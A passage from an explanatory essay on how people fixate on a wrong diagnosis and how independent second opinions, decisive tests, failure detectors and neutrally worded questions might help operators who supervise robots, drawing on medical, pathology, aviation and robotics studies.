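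A gate also checks only the quantities it sets limits for, such as speed and rate of descent. An aircraft can be within those limits while approaching a taxiway instead of a runway. Catching that error takes a different check, such as checking against the landing system, which the Air Canada crew hadn't tuned.

### A second person who hasn't heard the first answer

David Woods and colleagues reported in 1987 that people stuck on a wrong reading usually needed someone with a fresh point of view to free them. At Three Mile Island, for example, the supervisor of the incoming shift asked the crew to close a second valve in line with the one that had stuck open, according to the Chemical Processing podcast *Fixing Fixation Problems in the Chemical Industry*. They told him that wasn't the problem. He had them close it anyway, and the leak stopped. He didn't have to convince them first, because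 closing the valve was a quick test.

Newcomers lose their fresh view once someone explains what is going on. *Diagnostic Errors Induced by a Wrong a Priori Diagnosis* (Meyer, Filipovic and colleagues, 2021) measured how much one sentence can affect a diagnosis. Participants examined a simulated patient who was having a heart attack. The patient told some of them that the family doctor had called it an emergency, and told others that the doctor suspected a blood clot in the lungs.

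| Participants | Correct without a suggested diagnosis | Correct after the wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 92% | 27% |
| Physicians | 95% | 65% |

The physicians, who had typically graduated eight to ten years earlier, lost 30 percentage points and the students lost 65, so experience seems to have protected the physicians. But the physicians were in a separate experiment with only 44 people, which the researchers stopped early because the difference was already clear. Trials stopped for this reason tend to overstate the effect.

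Misleading introductions don't always do harm. In *The impact of the framing effect on performance*, a misleading handover did not delay medical officers' diagnosis of a simulated emergency under anaesthesia.

A colleague's diagnosis can sway specialists even when they have the evidence in front of them. In *Effect of Prior Diagnoses on Dermatopathologists' Interpretations of Melanocytic Lesions* (2022), 149 specialists diagnosed skin samples, then diagnosed the same samples again at least a year later. For some samples, the second time, they saw a colleague's diagnosis that was more or less serious than their own earlier one. They were 1.52 times as likely to move to a more serious diagnosis if the colleague's was more serious, and 1.38 times as likely to move to a less serious one if it was less serious. The pattern was similar among specialists who had said that such information didn't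 influence them at all.

Kerr, Longton and colleagues (2022), in *Histopathological diagnosis of cutaneous melanocytic lesions*, found no gain in accuracy when the first diagnosis was hidden from second readers. They compared single readers with groups of three, using the majority or middle diagnosis as each group's verdict.

| Readers | Verdict correct | All three agreed | All three agreed when the verdict was wrong |
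|---|---|---|---|
| One | 65.3% | – | – |
| Three, each seeing earlier diagnoses | 69.9% | 59.8% | 29.9% |
| Three, working independently | 69.2% | 49.9% | 19.0% |

Disagreement was more informative when readers worked independently. When the verdict was wrong, at least one independent reader dissented 81% of the time, compared with 70% when readers saw the earlier diagnoses. Independent readers also disagreed more often overall, and someone then has to resolve those disagreements. Kerr and colleagues suggest that the second reader give an independent opinion first and discuss the case afterwards if the two readers differ. In the cold store, a colleague on the phone would need to hear "it's minus thirteen and rising, what would you check?" before hearing "the defrost is running long".

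### Why a check can repeat the mistake

Suppose each reader misses one look-alike case in five. If their errors are independent, two readers will both miss one in 25. If the second reader adopts the first reader's answer half the time, both will miss three in 25. Readers who never speak to each other can also make the same error, because the same visible features mislead them. In the skin study, about one in five wrong verdicts from independent readers was unanimous.

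A person working alone can also gather new evidence without testing the assumption. In the heart-attack experiment, 52% of the physicians who had heard about a lung clot ordered a blood test for clotting, compared with 17% of the others. They were also more likely to examine the patient's legs, where such clots often start (35% compared with 5%). Both are sensible ways to investigate a clot, but the blood test can be positive for many other reasons, and finding that the legs are normal doesn't show that the patient is having a heart attack.

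A test that gives different results for the two conditions helped. Of the 23 physicians given the wrong suggestion, 21 either made the right diagnosis or ordered a full heart trace, which would probably have exposed the error. Only 54% of the students given the wrong suggestion did either, and knowing the typical symptoms of a heart attack did not make them more likely to ask the patient about those symptoms.

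Even the right test can fail if the person interprets the result using the original assumption. Surgeons did this with most of the routine X-rays that showed a duct injury. One remedy is to decide beforehand what result would count against the reading. For example, a surgeon might plan to stop the operation if the ducts near the liver don't appear on the X-ray, and not to resume until someone explains why. This applies the logic of an approach gate to interpreting results, and people would probably resist it in the same way when a result is inconvenient.

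### What carries over to robot supervision

Few of these measures have evidence from people supervising robots. The table separates direct tests from inference.

| Measure | Tested with robot operators? |
|---|---|
| Practice in telling look-alike failures apart | No. Inferred from residents |
| Checking the gripper log before responding to a drop | No. Inferred from surgery and aviation |
| A second operator who hasn't heard the first reading | No. Inferred from pathologists |
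| An automatic failure detector | Partly. One comparison with a skilled operator |
| Neutral wording of the robot's questions | No. Inferred from doctors |

The closest evidence for the first row comes from members of the public, who were better at judging an updated agent after seeing a case where its old and new versions differed most.

A failure detector raises an alarm when a robot's attempt at a task seems to be going wrong. Zhang and colleagues built one into the robot's control policy. As the policy refines each planned movement, an internal score should rise at every stage by an amount learned from demonstrations. If the score departs too far from this pattern over several successive plans, the robot signals for help. In simulation, the alarm sounded in 77.9% of failed attempts and 8.5% of successful ones, compared with 61.3% and 10.2% for an earlier method.

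An alarm is less likely to be right when the robot rarely fails, so the operator should trust it less. If the robot fails in 300 of 1,000 attempts, the detector will raise about 234 correct alarms and 60 false ones, so an alarm will be right 80% of the time. If the robot fails in only 50, there will be about 39 correct alarms and 81 false ones, and an alarm will be right 32% of the time. As the robot improves, "false alarm" becomes the familiar reading, much as "defrost" did for the technician. The absence of an alarm doesn't prove that the robot succeeded either, since the detector would miss 11 of those 50 failures.

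Zhang and colleagues also compared the detector with a skilled operator on real robots. In both conditions, a person took over during difficult attempts, and the researchers retrained the policy on the recoveries. When the detector timed the takeovers, the retrained policy stacked blocks successfully in 96.7% of attempts, compared with 58.3% when the operator timed them. For folding clothes, the figures were 98.3% and 55.0%. The detector's timing was evidently more useful for training, but the experiment didn't measure whether the operator had misread the failures or whether an alarm would have corrected the error.

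The alarm doesn't identify the cause of a problem, so an operator who already blames the grip could take it as confirmation that the bag is slipping. It also depends on the policy's own workings, so it may not go off when the policy carries out the wrong task smoothly.

Grislain and colleagues designed a separate model to detect that kind of failure by comparing pictures of the whole attempt with the instruction. To train it, they paired recordings of successful attempts with instructions for a similar task, such as lifting a block of another colour. The model correctly judged about 90% of simulated attempts and, after a little extra training for the real setting, 74% of real ones. Guessing would score about 50% on their main simulated data set, because half of its examples were mismatches. If the model were 74% accurate on both successes and failures, and one attempt in 20 failed, about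 seven in eight of its alarms would be false.

The detector and π0 are separate models, but they are related and might misunderstand the same instruction in the same way. The detector is adapted from PaliGemma 2, a Google model for pictures and text, and π0 was built on the first PaliGemma. Grislain and colleagues did not test whether the two share such errors. A log showing that the gripper opened on command doesn't depend on any interpretation of the instruction.

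### How to word a question to a remote operator

A robot that drops a bag could send its operator "Grip failed. Retry with more force?" or "The bag fell while I was carrying it. What happened?" The heart-attack experiment suggests that more operators would blame the grip after reading the first message. But this is an inference from doctors who could question and examine a patient, whereas a remote operator may have only a few pictures, which could make a leading message harder to resist. Leading wording can't explain every wrong answer, since Waymo's question in Austin named the danger and the agent still answered "No".

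A closed question can help if it is about a cue that distinguishes the look-alikes rather than about the conclusion. To answer "Are the stop arms out?", the agent only has to look at one thing, while "Is this a school bus with active signals?" also requires an interpretation. For a dropped bag, the robot could show the gripper log and ask whether the gripper opened before the bag fell. This works only for look-alikes that the designers know about. For the rest, the robot could ask the operator for a diagnosis before showing its own, as Kerr and colleagues propose for second opinions. Open questions take longer to answer, which matters when a car is waiting in traffic, but a company could measure both the delay and the errors by testing different wordings with its operators on recorded incidents.
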